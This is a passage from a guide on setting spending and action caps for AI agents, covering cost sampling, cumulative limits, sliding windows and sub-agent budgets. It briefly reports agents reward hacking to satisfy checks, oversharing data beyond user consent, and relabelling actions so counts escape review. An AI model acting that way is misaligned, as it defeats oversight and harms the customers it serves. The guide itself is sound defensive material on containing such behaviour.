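Prepaid credit caps spending only when automatic refills are off. If a customer loads $1,000, spending stops when it runs out. Many services offer to refill the balance automatically, and with that setting on, the $1,000 is the size of each payment, not a limit on the total.

*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had been writing code with Claude over a weekend and had set the wallet to add $1,000 each time it ran out. The charges went to a card without further approval, and Jenkins noticed them only when he checked a usage dashboard over dinner. Many of Maxio's employees have spending limits and must ask for more, but Jenkins had no limit.

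That weekend's $1,000 was an annoyance, but the stuck support agent would empty such a wallet every two hours. Twelve refills in a day would come to $12,000, the same as the loss with the late email. The card's credit limit might be the first thing to stop the charges. On Claude's Team plans, the owner sets the refill amount and the monthly spend limit in separate steps, and only the monthly limit caps the total.

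## Choosing the number from the cost of past runs

A limit that reliably stops spending can still be set at the wrong amount. If the support desk's cap is too low, it ends runs that were about to answer the customer, after the company has paid for them, and if it is too high, the company pays for long runs that were never going to succeed. The operator can use records of past runs to estimate how many runs of each kind a given cap would produce.

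Most published cost measurements come from coding agents, because a program's tests quickly show whether a run succeeded. The dollar amounts won't apply to a support-desk agent, but the same method can be used for one.

### How much the cost of a run varies

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks built from real GitHub issues. Each model tried each task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. Total tokens differed by up to a factor of 30 between runs of the same task, but typically the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

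Newer models show a similar spread. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the open model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five of the same tasks, varying the wording of the task and how much the model was allowed to think, with 15 identical runs of each combination. The cost of identical runs typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34. This means roughly that if a job usually costs $1, about two thirds of its runs will cost between 75 cents and $1.34. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found a median ratio of 1.6 in their own recordings of open models.

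A task's cost usually varies only modestly between runs, and most of the variation comes from the task and the settings. The median costs of Smékal's five tasks ranged from 11 cents to $1.16. The same tasks cost nearly five times as much at the highest thinking setting as at the lowest.

A workload that mixes many tasks tends to be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very expensive runs make up a large share of the total cost. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of Claude and Codex coding sessions, found that a few very long sessions dominated. The average is a poor basis for a cap in such a workload because it is well above the cost of an ordinary run and jumps whenever the sample includes another very expensive one, so the operator needs to see the whole distribution.

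### Estimates made before the run

With a good estimate of each task's cost, the operator could set a separate cap for each one, but human judgment gives only a weak estimate. Software engineers had rated the benchmark's tasks by how long a person would need. Bai and colleagues compared that ranking with actual token use and found a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour.

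The models did little better at predicting their own use. Bai and colleagues let each agent explore the code and run commands, but told it to output a token estimate instead of a fix. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, so the estimates accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. Every model also guessed too low, so a cap set at the model's own estimate would stop many runs that were going normally. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate cost about a third as much as the task itself, and the estimates from two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task.

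One cheap trial run of the task works much better. Smékal used four tasks to learn how cost changes with the wording and the thinking setting, then predicted the cost of the fifth. With no trial on the new task, the median error was 161%. A single trial costing 11 cents reduced it to 36% and raised the correlation with the cost of individual runs from 0.08 to 0.72. To cover the typical cost in 90% of the settings, the operator would have to multiply the prediction by 1.9, so a job predicted to cost 50 cents would get a cap of about 95 cents. Individual runs can cost more than is typical for their setting, so a cap on single runs needs some extra room. These results come from one model and five tasks.

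Trial runs suit a job that repeats, such as a nightly report, because one trial helps estimate the cost of every later run. They make no sense for a support ticket, since a trial would cost about as much as answering the ticket. The support desk therefore has to set one cap for a whole class of tickets.

### What the extra spending buys

Bai and colleagues also ranked each task's four runs by cost. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Yang and colleagues found that when one run of a task succeeded and another failed, the more expensive run was the successful one in 36% to 58% of cases, which is close to chance.

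All eight models in Bai's study solved the same 230 tasks, and all eight failed another 100. The models generally used more tokens on the tasks they all failed, and for Kimi K2 the difference was about 2 million tokens per task. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognize a task they can't solve, so they keep exploring.

An operator therefore has to count failed runs in the price of the successful ones. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, use this measure:

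cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

The number of tokens needed per success rises quickly on long tasks. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long software tasks in which runs averaged 27.2 million tokens and no agent succeeded more than 30% of the time. An agent with average token use and a 30% success rate would need about 91 million tokens per success.

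The operator should do this calculation in dollars, because a change that reduces tokens can raise the bill. Weinberger and Hozez tested tools that compress what a coding agent reads. The most aggressive one removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Compression could save little because most of the bill was for cached text, and tool results accounted for only about 3% of the bill. The agents also took extra turns to find or check what the compression had removed, and each extra turn resent the whole history. Runs in the main experiment averaged only four or five turns, and tool results make up more of the cost in longer runs.

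The second effect applies to long runs too. Suppose a tool trims 1,000 tokens from a help article that the support agent reads halfway through a 100-turn run. At the Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, that saves about 2 cents. If the agent then needs one more turn at the end to look up the missing passage, that turn costs nearly 6 cents.

### Taking the sample

To build the record, the operator lets the agent work through real tasks with no working cap and notes what each run cost and whether it succeeded. A high emergency ceiling is still sensible. Smékal's final runs had one of $4 and 120 turns. A run that reaches the ceiling should be recorded as costing at least what it had spent by then, because leaving it out would make the record understate how much runs can cost. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of what drives the cost of coding agents, used a collection of runs that excluded any that had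 reached their turn limit, so it treats its medians as only indicative.

Someone or something other than the agent has to judge success. In Yang's recordings, the benchmark's hidden tests rejected about 30% of the patches that passed the agent's own tests. In SWE-Marathon, 13.8% of runs showed *reward hacking*, in which the agent finds a way to satisfy the check without doing the work. The support desk could count a ticket as a success if the customer doesn't reopen it within a week, and have a person read a random selection of tickets.

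The higher the cost percentile an operator wants the sample to reach, the more runs it needs. The *99th percentile* is the cost that 99% of runs stay below, so the chance that all *n* runs in a sample stay below it is 0.99ⁿ. That chance first drops under 5% at 299 runs, which is therefore the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including a run above the true 99th percentile. A sample of 100 runs has only a 63% chance. For the 95th percentile, 59 runs are enough.

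The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same mix of work the agent will face later. The support desk receives 299 tickets in less than a day, but a day with an outage or a new release is a poor sample. Tickets drawn at random from several weeks come closer to meeting these assumptions.

The simplest way to turn the sample into a cap is to choose a percentile, which sets how often the cap will stop a run. Anthropic suggests the 99th percentile as a starting point for its advisory budgets. A hard limit at that level would stop about four of the desk's 400 daily tickets, and one at the 75th percentile would stop about 100. But a percentile doesn't show whether the stopped runs would have succeeded, which is the reason to record success as well as cost.

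### A worked example with 100 runs

Suppose the support desk tests its agent on 100 harder tickets, which require a search through the customer's server logs.

| Cost of the run | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 60 | 54 |
| $3 | 25 | 18 |
| $8 | 10 | 4 |
| $40 | 5 | 0 |

The runs cost $415 in total and 76 succeeded, an average of $5.46 per success. Nearly half of the money went to five runs that produced nothing.

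To find the effect of a $3 cap, the operator keeps the 85 runs that cost $3 or less, which come to $135, and charges $3 for each of the other 15, which adds $45. The total is $180 for 72 successes, or $2.50 each. The same calculation for other caps gives this:

| Cap | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success | Extra cost compared with the row above | Extra successes | Cost of each extra success |
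|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | 54 | $1.85 | | | |
| $3 | $180 | 72 | $2.50 | $80 | 18 | $4.44 |
| $8 | $255 | 76 | $3.36 | $75 | 4 | $18.75 |
| none | $415 | 76 | $5.46 | $160 | 0 | |

An operator should raise the cap as long as the extra successes are worth more than they cost. The last column shows the cost of each extra success. Raising the cap from $1 to $3 adds 18 successes at $4.44 each. Raising it from $3 to $8 adds four more at $18.75 each, and removing it adds none. The $1 cap has the lowest cost per success, but it gives up all 22 of these successes, most of which were cheap.

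The right cap therefore depends on what a success is worth. If a person has to take over whenever the agent fails, and that costs the company $12 a ticket, a success is worth $12 and the best cap is $3. Including staff time, the 100 tickets cost $652 with the $1 cap, $516 with $3, $543 with $8 and $703 with no cap. If the tickets need a specialist at $30 each, the best cap is $8. If a success is worth only $4, the best cap is $1.

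Percentiles would have led to quite different choices. The 99th percentile of this sample is $40, and a cap there would have saved nothing.

A round number chosen without looking at the data can be worse than a lower one. With a $2 cap, the 60 cheap runs finish as before and the other 40 stop at $2, for a total of $140. That is $40 more than with the $1 cap, for the same 54 successes. Plotting the runs in order of cost, with the successes marked, makes it easy to see ranges like this one, where raising the cap adds no successes.

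Real costs are more scattered than this, so the cap needs some room above the group it should let through. If the $3 tickets varied around $3 with the spread Smékal measured, a cap of exactly $3 would stop about half of them. A cap of $4 would stop about one in six, and a cap of $5.40 about one in 40.

The estimates are weakest for the most expensive runs, because there are fewest of them. Four successes out of ten $8 runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so each extra success between $3 and $8 could cost anywhere from about $10 to about $60. If the choice matters, the operator should collect a larger sample of expensive tickets before deciding.

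The same rule works for choosing a model. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2025) tested three models, now old, on 100 coding tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 75 tasks at $7.80 per success, and GPT 4.1 solved 62 at $5.19. Sonnet's 13 extra successes cost an additional $263, or about $20 each, even though the two averages are fairly close.

### The runs a cap cuts off

Once the operator has recorded runs without a cap, testing a cap takes only arithmetic because, as Yang and colleagues explain, a cap doesn't affect what the agent does until it ends the run. Comparing the same runs with and without the cap also removes most of the random variation. On one set of coding tasks, they calculated that detecting a change of two percentage points in the success rate would take 56 tasks with recorded runs and about 1,200 with fresh ones. The operator should choose the cap on one part of the record and check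 it on another, because luck partly determines which cap looks best on one sample.

This shortcut only works if the model has no information about the cap. If the harness shows the model how much is left, the model may work differently starting with the first turn, so the operator needs new runs.

Whether the model knows how many turns it has left probably explains much of a disagreement about how much a tight cap lowers the success rate. Gao and Peng set a turn limit at the 75th percentile of each model's uncapped runs. Costs fell by 24% to 68%, and the success rate hardly changed. Yang and colleagues applied the same limit to recorded runs of a newer open model, Qwen3.6-27B. Costs fell by only 13% to 21%, and the success rate dropped by 8 to 16 percentage points. Gao and Peng's harness told the model after every step how many turns remained, so the model could try to finish in time. Yang's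 cap cut runs off without warning. The models and harnesses also differed, so the reminder may not account for the whole gap. But an operator who sets a cap at the 75th percentile without the reminder could lose many runs that would have succeeded.

A cap that looks generous can still stop many runs that would have succeeded with more turns. Smékal first limited runs to 60 turns, and 112 runs hit the limit. When Smékal repeated them with a limit of 120 turns, 108 succeeded. The 60-turn limit mostly stopped runs that started from short task descriptions, because the agent needed more turns to work out what to do. A tight cap at a support desk could likewise affect customers who write one-line tickets the most.

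An operator who sets two caps should check which one stops the agent. *Scrouting* (2026), a study of how to assign coding tasks to models, gave each attempt 50 turns and $2. Between 17% and 48% of attempts hit the turn cap, depending on the model, while the dollar cap stopped only five attempts in total. When an agent reached a cap, the harness submitted whatever it had written. These submissions accounted for 24 of Claude Opus 4.6's successes and 33 of GPT-5.2's, and without them the models' success rates would have been 9 and 12 points lower. In Yang's test of the 75th-percentile limit, submitting unfinished work also reduced the loss, to 4.3 points at most. How much a cap lowers the success rate therefore depends partly on whether the harness keeps the agent's unfinished work.

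When partial work is useless, stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes the money already spent and loses the value of the success. In the worked example, a $3 cap produces four fewer successes than an $8 cap. At $12 each, that costs $48 in staff time, but the lower cap saves $75 on the agent, so the desk saves $27 overall.

Rerunning a failed task is rarely a cheap way to recover. In Yang's data, a second independent run succeeded only 16% of the time after the first failed. At $3 a run, each extra success would cost $18.75, the same as each extra success gained by raising the cap from $3 to $8.

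Some rules stop a run based on evidence from the run itself instead of at a fixed limit. Yang and colleagues tested a rule that stops a coding agent once its tests have passed twice on the same version of the code. In a repeat test, the rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the success rate by one percentage point, although the data couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points. *EET* (2026) describes a method that learns from earlier runs when to stop. It cut the cost of three coding agents by 19% to 55%, and their success rates stayed the same or rose. Some harnesses start with a low cap and extend it when a run shows progress.

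These rules can save more than a fixed cap while losing fewer successes, but they don't replace one. For four of Yang's eight models, their own tests rarely passed, so the rule almost never stopped them. A support desk has no automatic tests. Even good rules save far less than would be possible with perfect hindsight, which could have saved Yang and colleagues 73% to 90% of the cost without losing any successes. For Qwen3.6-27B, nearly half of that saving came from abandoning runs that never succeeded, and nobody yet has a reliable way to identify those early.

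### When to choose the number again

A cap based on past runs fits only the model, settings and mix of tasks in those runs. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 on the same tasks. When Smékal replaced a full task description with a short account of the problem, costs rose by about 30% on average, but by 13% on one task and 115% on another. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) had five models solve the same 100 programming problems in four languages. Agents generated 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml, a less common language, as in Python, and most succeeded about as often in both languages. A team that moved from Python to OCaml without raising its cap would stop more runs that were going well.

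The operator should take a new sample after changing the model, the thinking setting, the instructions or the kind of task. If only prices change, the operator can recalculate the cost of the old runs from their records.

A working cap also removes the data needed to revise it. Once the desk stops every run at $3, its records contain no $8 runs, so nobody can tell whether the tickets that used to cost $8 have become easier to solve. The desk can exempt a random one in 20 runs from the cap and let them continue to the emergency ceiling. With 400 tickets a day, that gives 20 uncapped runs a day and a fresh sample of 299 in 15 days. In the meantime, the desk can watch what share of runs hit the cap. If it climbs from the 15% predicted by the original sample to 30%, then even if no change was announced, something affecting the cost of runs has changed.

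### Caps set by the loss the operator can bear

The method so far assumes that future runs will look like past ones, but a runaway run may be too rare to appear in the sample. If none of 299 runs went out of control, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by the same calculation that gave the 299. At 400 tickets a day, that would be up to four runaway runs a day. The company in the Mandiant case could not have predicted the hour that cost it $50,000 from any realistic sample.

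For such events, the operator works from how much the company could bear to lose before somebody noticed. Suppose the support desk can bear a loss of $500 overnight, when about 100 tickets arrive and nobody is watching. A fault in the customer database could send all 100 runs to their cap, so the cap can be at most $5 per run. The $3 figure from the worked example is lower, so the operator uses that.

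If 400 tickets could arrive before anyone noticed, the same calculation would give $1.25. A $1.25 cap on every run would lose the 18 successes that cost only $4.44 each. The desk would do better to keep the $3 cap and put a separate $500 limit on the night's total. The value of a success is a good basis for the cap on one run, but the limit on many runs is better based on how much the desk can afford to lose.

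Sometimes the acceptable loss has to set the cap on a single run too. A new agent has no records, so the operator can only start from a loss the company would accept and loosen the cap as data comes in. A success can also be worth so much that the value rule allows more than the company can afford to lose. If an agent is investigating an outage that costs $10,000 an hour, it may be worth spending thousands of dollars on the chance of ending it an hour sooner, but a small company still can't let one run spend its monthly budget. For actions such as sending emails and issuing refunds, the bill reflects almost none of the harm, so the cap has to be based on how many mistakes the staff could correct.

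A further difficulty with budgets for people is that a company may have no good count of successes. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks and compared their token use with their *commits*, the changes they saved to the company's code. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of spending was 39 to 240 times the 10th. When an engineer spent twice as much as usual in a week, commits rose by only about 10%. Some of the spending not reflected in commits may have been waste, but commits miss a lot of work. In nearly nine out of ten assessments of a coding agent in a company survey, technical staff said they had also used it for something other than writing code, such as research or planning.

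Setting each engineer's budget in proportion to commits would cut off some people doing useful work and give others far more than they need. Past spending is a better guide, because the engineers who spent the most were largely the same people throughout the five weeks. A company could set each person's limit at a few times their usual weekly spending, which would still catch an agent left running over a weekend, and base the company-wide limit on how much it can afford to lose.

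## Limits on single actions and limits on the total

Suppose the support desk lets its agent issue refunds of up to $50 without asking anyone. A billing fault then overcharges 1,000 customers by $49 each, and all of them write in. The agent can refund every one without breaking the limit, so the company pays out $49,000. Paying may well be the right decision, but somebody at the company would want to make it, and the $50 limit doesn't require the agent to ask.

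A limit on the size of one action bounds the harm from one mistake. A *cumulative limit* caps the total of many actions, such as $1,000 of refunds in any 24 hours. The desk needs both, because with only the cumulative limit the agent could mistakenly send the full $1,000 to one customer.

### How one large amount becomes many small ones

Agents can split large amounts without trying to evade a limit. They break tasks into steps, and the size of each step often depends on how a company stores its data. Suppose a customer asks for $196 back because the company kept charging for a cancelled service. The billing system holds four monthly charges of $49, so the agent issues four refunds of $49, and the $50 limit allows each one. If the company billed every four months, the agent would issue one refund of $196, which would go to a person for approval.

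*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cumulative sum violation" for a series of actions that are each within the limit for a single action but together exceed the limit on the total. In the paper's example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 on one purchase without approval and up to $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90 in a day, for a total of $270. A more accurate check on single purchases wouldn't help, because each purchase is within its limit. The company has to add a check that keeps a running sum. The paper's cases are constructed, so they show how the failure happens but not how common it is.

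The running sum also has to cover the right things. Each limit in this table looks reasonable by itself:

| Where the amount splits | Limit in force | What can happen | What the total has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | $50 per agent | ten agents refund $50 each, $500 in all | every agent working on the task |
| Tools | $50 per refund, $50 per store credit | one customer receives $100 | every tool that gives customers money |
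| Accounts | $50 per customer account | a customer with three accounts receives $150 | all accounts of the same customer |
| Time | $100 a day, reset at midnight | the agent pays out $200 around midnight | any period of 24 hours |

The problem in the accounts row is often the hardest to fix. Kurady and colleagues point out that if the records don't show which accounts belong together, keeping more history won't produce the right total.

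A limit can also fail when the check comes too early. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that sends any applicant with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The first document lists $210,000, so the application passes. A later document adds $75,000, but the system doesn't repeat the check. The limit can also change after the check. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit. A harness can avoid both problems by comparing the current total with the current limit immediately before the money moves.

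### The market-access rule and Knight Capital

Stockbrokers ran into this problem when computers began placing orders faster than people could watch them. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and goes unnoticed for two minutes. By then it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total. Each order is worth only $6,000, so a limit on single orders could stop them only if it were too low to be useful.

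Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It requires automatic controls that reject single orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. It also requires controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset total. Both kinds of control must check an order before it reaches the market.

The SEC decided that brokers should count orders toward the total when they send them, instead of counting only completed trades as one commenter suggested, because a firm can take on a great deal of risk very quickly. It allowed brokers to count an order at less than its full value if, based on a sound model, the order will probably not go through. For the support desk, the equivalent is to count a refund when the agent requests it, instead of when the bank reports it days later.

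The deadline for complying with most of the rule was July 2011. On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in a way the rule was meant to prevent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old part of the program, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each customer order and stopped the program when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, customer orders activated the old code on that server. Without the counter, it kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers'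 orders were complete.

In 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades averaging about 100 shares each. It ended up with mistaken positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

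Knight did have a $2 million limit on the total position in the account where the unexplained trades collected, but it hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. If the unwanted positions built up evenly, they passed $2 million in about a second. The firm's monitoring screen relied on people to notice a problem. It didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the old code, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too.

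Several things went wrong at Knight. A working limit on the total would not have prevented the faulty installation, but it would have ended the trading almost immediately. Many brokers still have trouble setting such limits at a reasonable level. *Market Access Rule* lists unreasonable aggregate daily limits among the problems that FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, finds at firms.

### Bank reports and the offence of structuring

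US banks have to report any cash transaction over $10,000 to the government, as the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates explains in *31 U.S. Code § 5324*. Because the threshold applies to single transactions, people who want to avoid a report have a reason to split a large deposit into smaller ones. Congress made splitting deposits to avoid a report a crime, known as *structuring*.

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies only to someone who acts "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. A café owner who deposits $6,000 of takings every evening is not structuring, even though the deposits soon total far more than $10,000. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. It rises to ten if the offender is also breaking another US law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in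 12 months, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute.

A rule about purpose suits people, because a court can look at what they knew and why they acted. It doesn't help much with the support agent's four refunds of $49. The agent was following the billing records, so an instruction not to split payments to avoid the limit wouldn't obviously apply. A cumulative limit works whatever the reason for the split, so the operator doesn't have to determine the agent's purpose.

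### Fixed and sliding windows

Most cumulative limits cover a period, or *window*. With a *fixed window*, the count resets to zero at a set time. If the cap is $100 a day and the count resets at midnight, an agent can spend $100 at 11:58 p.m. and another $100 at 12:02 a.m., for a total of $200 in four minutes, without breaking the cap.

A *sliding window* always covers the most recent 24 hours. The harness allows a payment only if

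new payment + all payments in the past 24 hours ≤ cap

Suppose an agent can spend at most $100 in any 24 hours. It spends $60 at 3 p.m. on Monday and $40 at 11:58 p.m. At midnight it still can't spend anything. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday the $60 no longer counts toward the limit, so the agent can spend up to $60 again.

A rolling window takes more storage than a fixed one, because the harness has to keep the time and amount of every payment in the window instead of one number and a date. For a desk that handles 400 tickets a day, the extra storage is trivial. A much busier service can store hourly totals instead and count each hour until all of it has left the window. That takes about 25 numbers and makes the limit slightly stricter, because a payment counts for up to 25 hours instead of 24.

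A fixed window is good enough when there is little activity around the reset. Matrix Executions, a broker, resets its customers' daily limits overnight before the next trading day, when a burst of orders on both sides of the reset is unlikely. But an agent may be as active at midnight as at noon, and it could use its full cap just before the reset and again just after. An operator who keeps a fixed window should therefore set the cap at half of what the company could stand to lose in a few minutes.

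*APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, adds up an agent's spending in a fixed daily window and blocks any payment that would take the total past a daily budget of 100. *AESP* (2026), another payment design, combines a limit on each transaction with rolling totals for the day, week and month. The longer windows limit losses that build up without breaking the daily limit. An agent that wrongly pays out $100 every day stays within a $100 daily limit but pays out $3,000 in 30 days. Adding a limit of $800 in any 30 days would cap the loss over that period at $800.

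AESP also lets an agent have several sets of limits at once, such as one for everyday use and one for emergencies, and it approves a payment if any one set allows it. Operators should be careful with this feature because a loose set can make a stricter one ineffective. If somebody creates an emergency allowance of $5,000 a day during an outage and forgets to remove it, the everyday limit of $100 no longer restricts any payment that the emergency allowance covers.

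### Dividing a total among sub-agents

Ten sub-agents with $50 each have a combined cap of $500, even if the agent that started them had only $50. To keep the total at $50, the operator has to make sure the budgets sum to no more than that.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives the rule for agents that start other agents, which may start still more:

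an agent's own costs + the budgets of all its sub-agents ≤ the agent's budget

An agent's budget must cover what it keeps for itself and what it gives its sub-agents. If this holds for every agent, and every agent stays within its budget, the whole group stays within the main agent's budget. Suppose the main agent has $50, keeps $5 for itself and gives three sub-agents $15 each, which adds up to exactly $50. If one of the three then plans to start two helpers with $10 each, it has promised $20 out of $15, and a check that covered only the main agent would not catch this. Software can check the whole plan before the first model call and reject a bad one before any money is spent. Retries have to draw on the same budget, or each new attempt would add to the total budget.

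This check only works if the operator knows in advance which agents will run. If an agent starts helpers partway through, the harness can transfer part of its budget to them at that moment. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from the parent's budget, so a parent with $50 that hands over $15 has $35 left. It also prevents a parent with a limit from creating a sub-agent without one. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with $50 could hand over minus $10 and end up with $60. The next version fixed this.

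The operator still has to decide how much each sub-agent gets. Ye and Tan recommend holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs and dividing the rest equally, by expected difficulty, or on request up to a ceiling. If an operator has $50 for ten sub-agents and holds back 10%, equal shares are $4.50 each. If two tasks each look three times as hard as any of the other eight, those two get about $9.64 each and the others about $3.21.

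Fixed shares leave money with agents that don't need it. Ye and Tan's method returns unused money to a common pool when an agent finishes. If six of the ten sub-agents with equal shares finish after spending $2 each, they return a total of $15. With the $5 held back, the pool then contains $20 for the four still working.

Under the stricter arrangement described in the SEC's release, a broker may divide a customer's $1,000,000 limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it may not raise the limit at one exchange because the customer has used little at the others. The broker has to refuse a customer who wants to place $300,000 of orders at one exchange, even if most of the $1,000,000 is unused. The advantage is that no exchange needs information about activity at the other four. A common pool leaves less of the limit unused, but every agent has to draw on one up-to-date balance, and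 keeping that balance accurate when several agents spend at once is an enforcement problem.

### What to add up when the effect is not money

Dollars are easy to add up, but emails, deleted records and people contacted are harder because the operator has to decide what counts as one of them and which actions count as the same kind.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats a budget as a list of separate numbers, such as cents and counts of particular effects. Unless the operator defines a conversion, an agent can't trade one for another, so saving $10 doesn't let it send more emails. A sub-agent must stay within its parent's remaining amount for every item on the list.

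The effect of a cap depends on the unit it counts. In *R³-Bench* (2026), a test of how models divide a fixed allowance among several problems, one command counts as one action however much computing it contains. A cap on the support agent's database commands has the same flaw, since one command can close thousands of tickets. A cap of 100 emails a day allows 100 messages to one customer, or one message to a mailing list of 4,000 people. The desk needs one cap on the number of people contacted and another on messages per person, because contacting too many people and contacting one person too often are different kinds of harm.

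If the desk caps deletions at 20 a day, it has to decide whether archiving a record, merging two records or overwriting every field in one also counts. An agent could blank 500 customer records without calling the delete tool, and the customers' details would still be lost. It is better to define the total by the result it should limit, in this case the loss of customer data that the company can't restore from a backup within a day, and then list every tool that can cause that loss.

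The agent should not be able to change the count by relabelling its own actions. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that sends any application with three or more problems to a senior person. The software finds four problems in one application, but then one step corrects an address, another removes a duplicate claim and a third dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. Each decision is defensible, but together they reduce the count to one, so nobody senior looks at the application. The same thing could happen at the support desk if mass emails labelled "service notice" didn't count toward the cap and the agent chose the labels. Kurady and colleagues recommend recounting from the original records under the policy's own definitions. They also warn that a second language model doing the recount may make the same questionable decisions as the first.

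Some operators will want a single cap that covers every action, which means giving each action a risk weight. The desk could count 1 point for closing a ticket, 2 for an email, 10 for a refund and 50 for deleting an account, with a cap of 500 points a day. These weights make one deleted account as bad as 25 emails, and nobody has measured whether that is true. They also let the agent delete up to ten accounts on a day when it sends few emails. Weights are reasonable for minor effects that resemble each other, but irreversible actions should have their own cap.

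*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, sets separate budgets for tool calls, tokens, time and the risk of a harmful change. It limits that risk using an estimate of how often the agent's changes break the rules, which must be based on a stated set of incidents and an independent check. Few support desks could produce such an estimate, so it would probably be more honest for them to just count risky actions.

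Even with money, limiting the number of actions can work better than limiting the amount. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves one alternative recipient for each payment and lets the agent redirect at most one payment. Later the payer decides to redirect the payment of 12, but the payment system can't confirm that decision before the payments are due.

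If the operator limits the amount redirected, the limit has to be at least 12, or the agent couldn't make that correction. But a limit of 12 also allows the agent to redirect all three small payments. In the worst case, a compromised agent sends the 12 to the old recipient and redirects the three small payments, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the operator instead allows only one redirected payment, the worst case is 16. No rule could achieve a lower worst case without trustworthy information about which version is current.

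The advantage is smaller with more realistic amounts. Zheng and colleagues found that the count reduced the worst-case loss by 16% to 17% on simulated bank transfers and by 3% on a set of test purchases they built. If all the payments are the same size, the two limits work equally well. The payer had approved one correction, so a count was the natural way to enforce that approval. The desk could similarly use a rule such as one goodwill refund per customer per month, alongside the dollar limit.

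### Harm that does not add up to a total

Some combinations of actions are harmful even though there is no quantity to add up. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential document and to send email outside the company. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary access controls check each request separately, so they don't stop the agent from doing one and then the other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes a related point about people who approve an agent's actions. Highlighting the recipient of a payment is enough if the recipient is forbidden, but it doesn't help if the action is harmful only because of what came before it.

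Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested an agent that ran on an open model. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent shared more than the user had agreed to, although each action passed its own check. A guard that compared each action with the user's intention made no measurable difference. A guard that also checked how the actions combined eliminated the oversharing.

Even the history of a whole run isn't always enough to detect a violation. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may tell other people when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the assistant offers different meeting times depending on whether a busy slot is a job interview or an ordinary meeting, it reveals something about the reason. Each offered slot is free, so no single run looks wrong, and only a comparison of two runs shows the difference. None of the six commercial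 and research guardrails they surveyed compares runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided every kind of failure in their tests, but they attribute this to the model's behavior, since no monitor had caught anything.

A running total is the simplest use of an agent's history, and it is worth having. An operator worried about leaks also has to track what the agent has read, and may remove its permission to send anything outside the company once it has opened a confidential file.

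### Spending limits in agent payment systems

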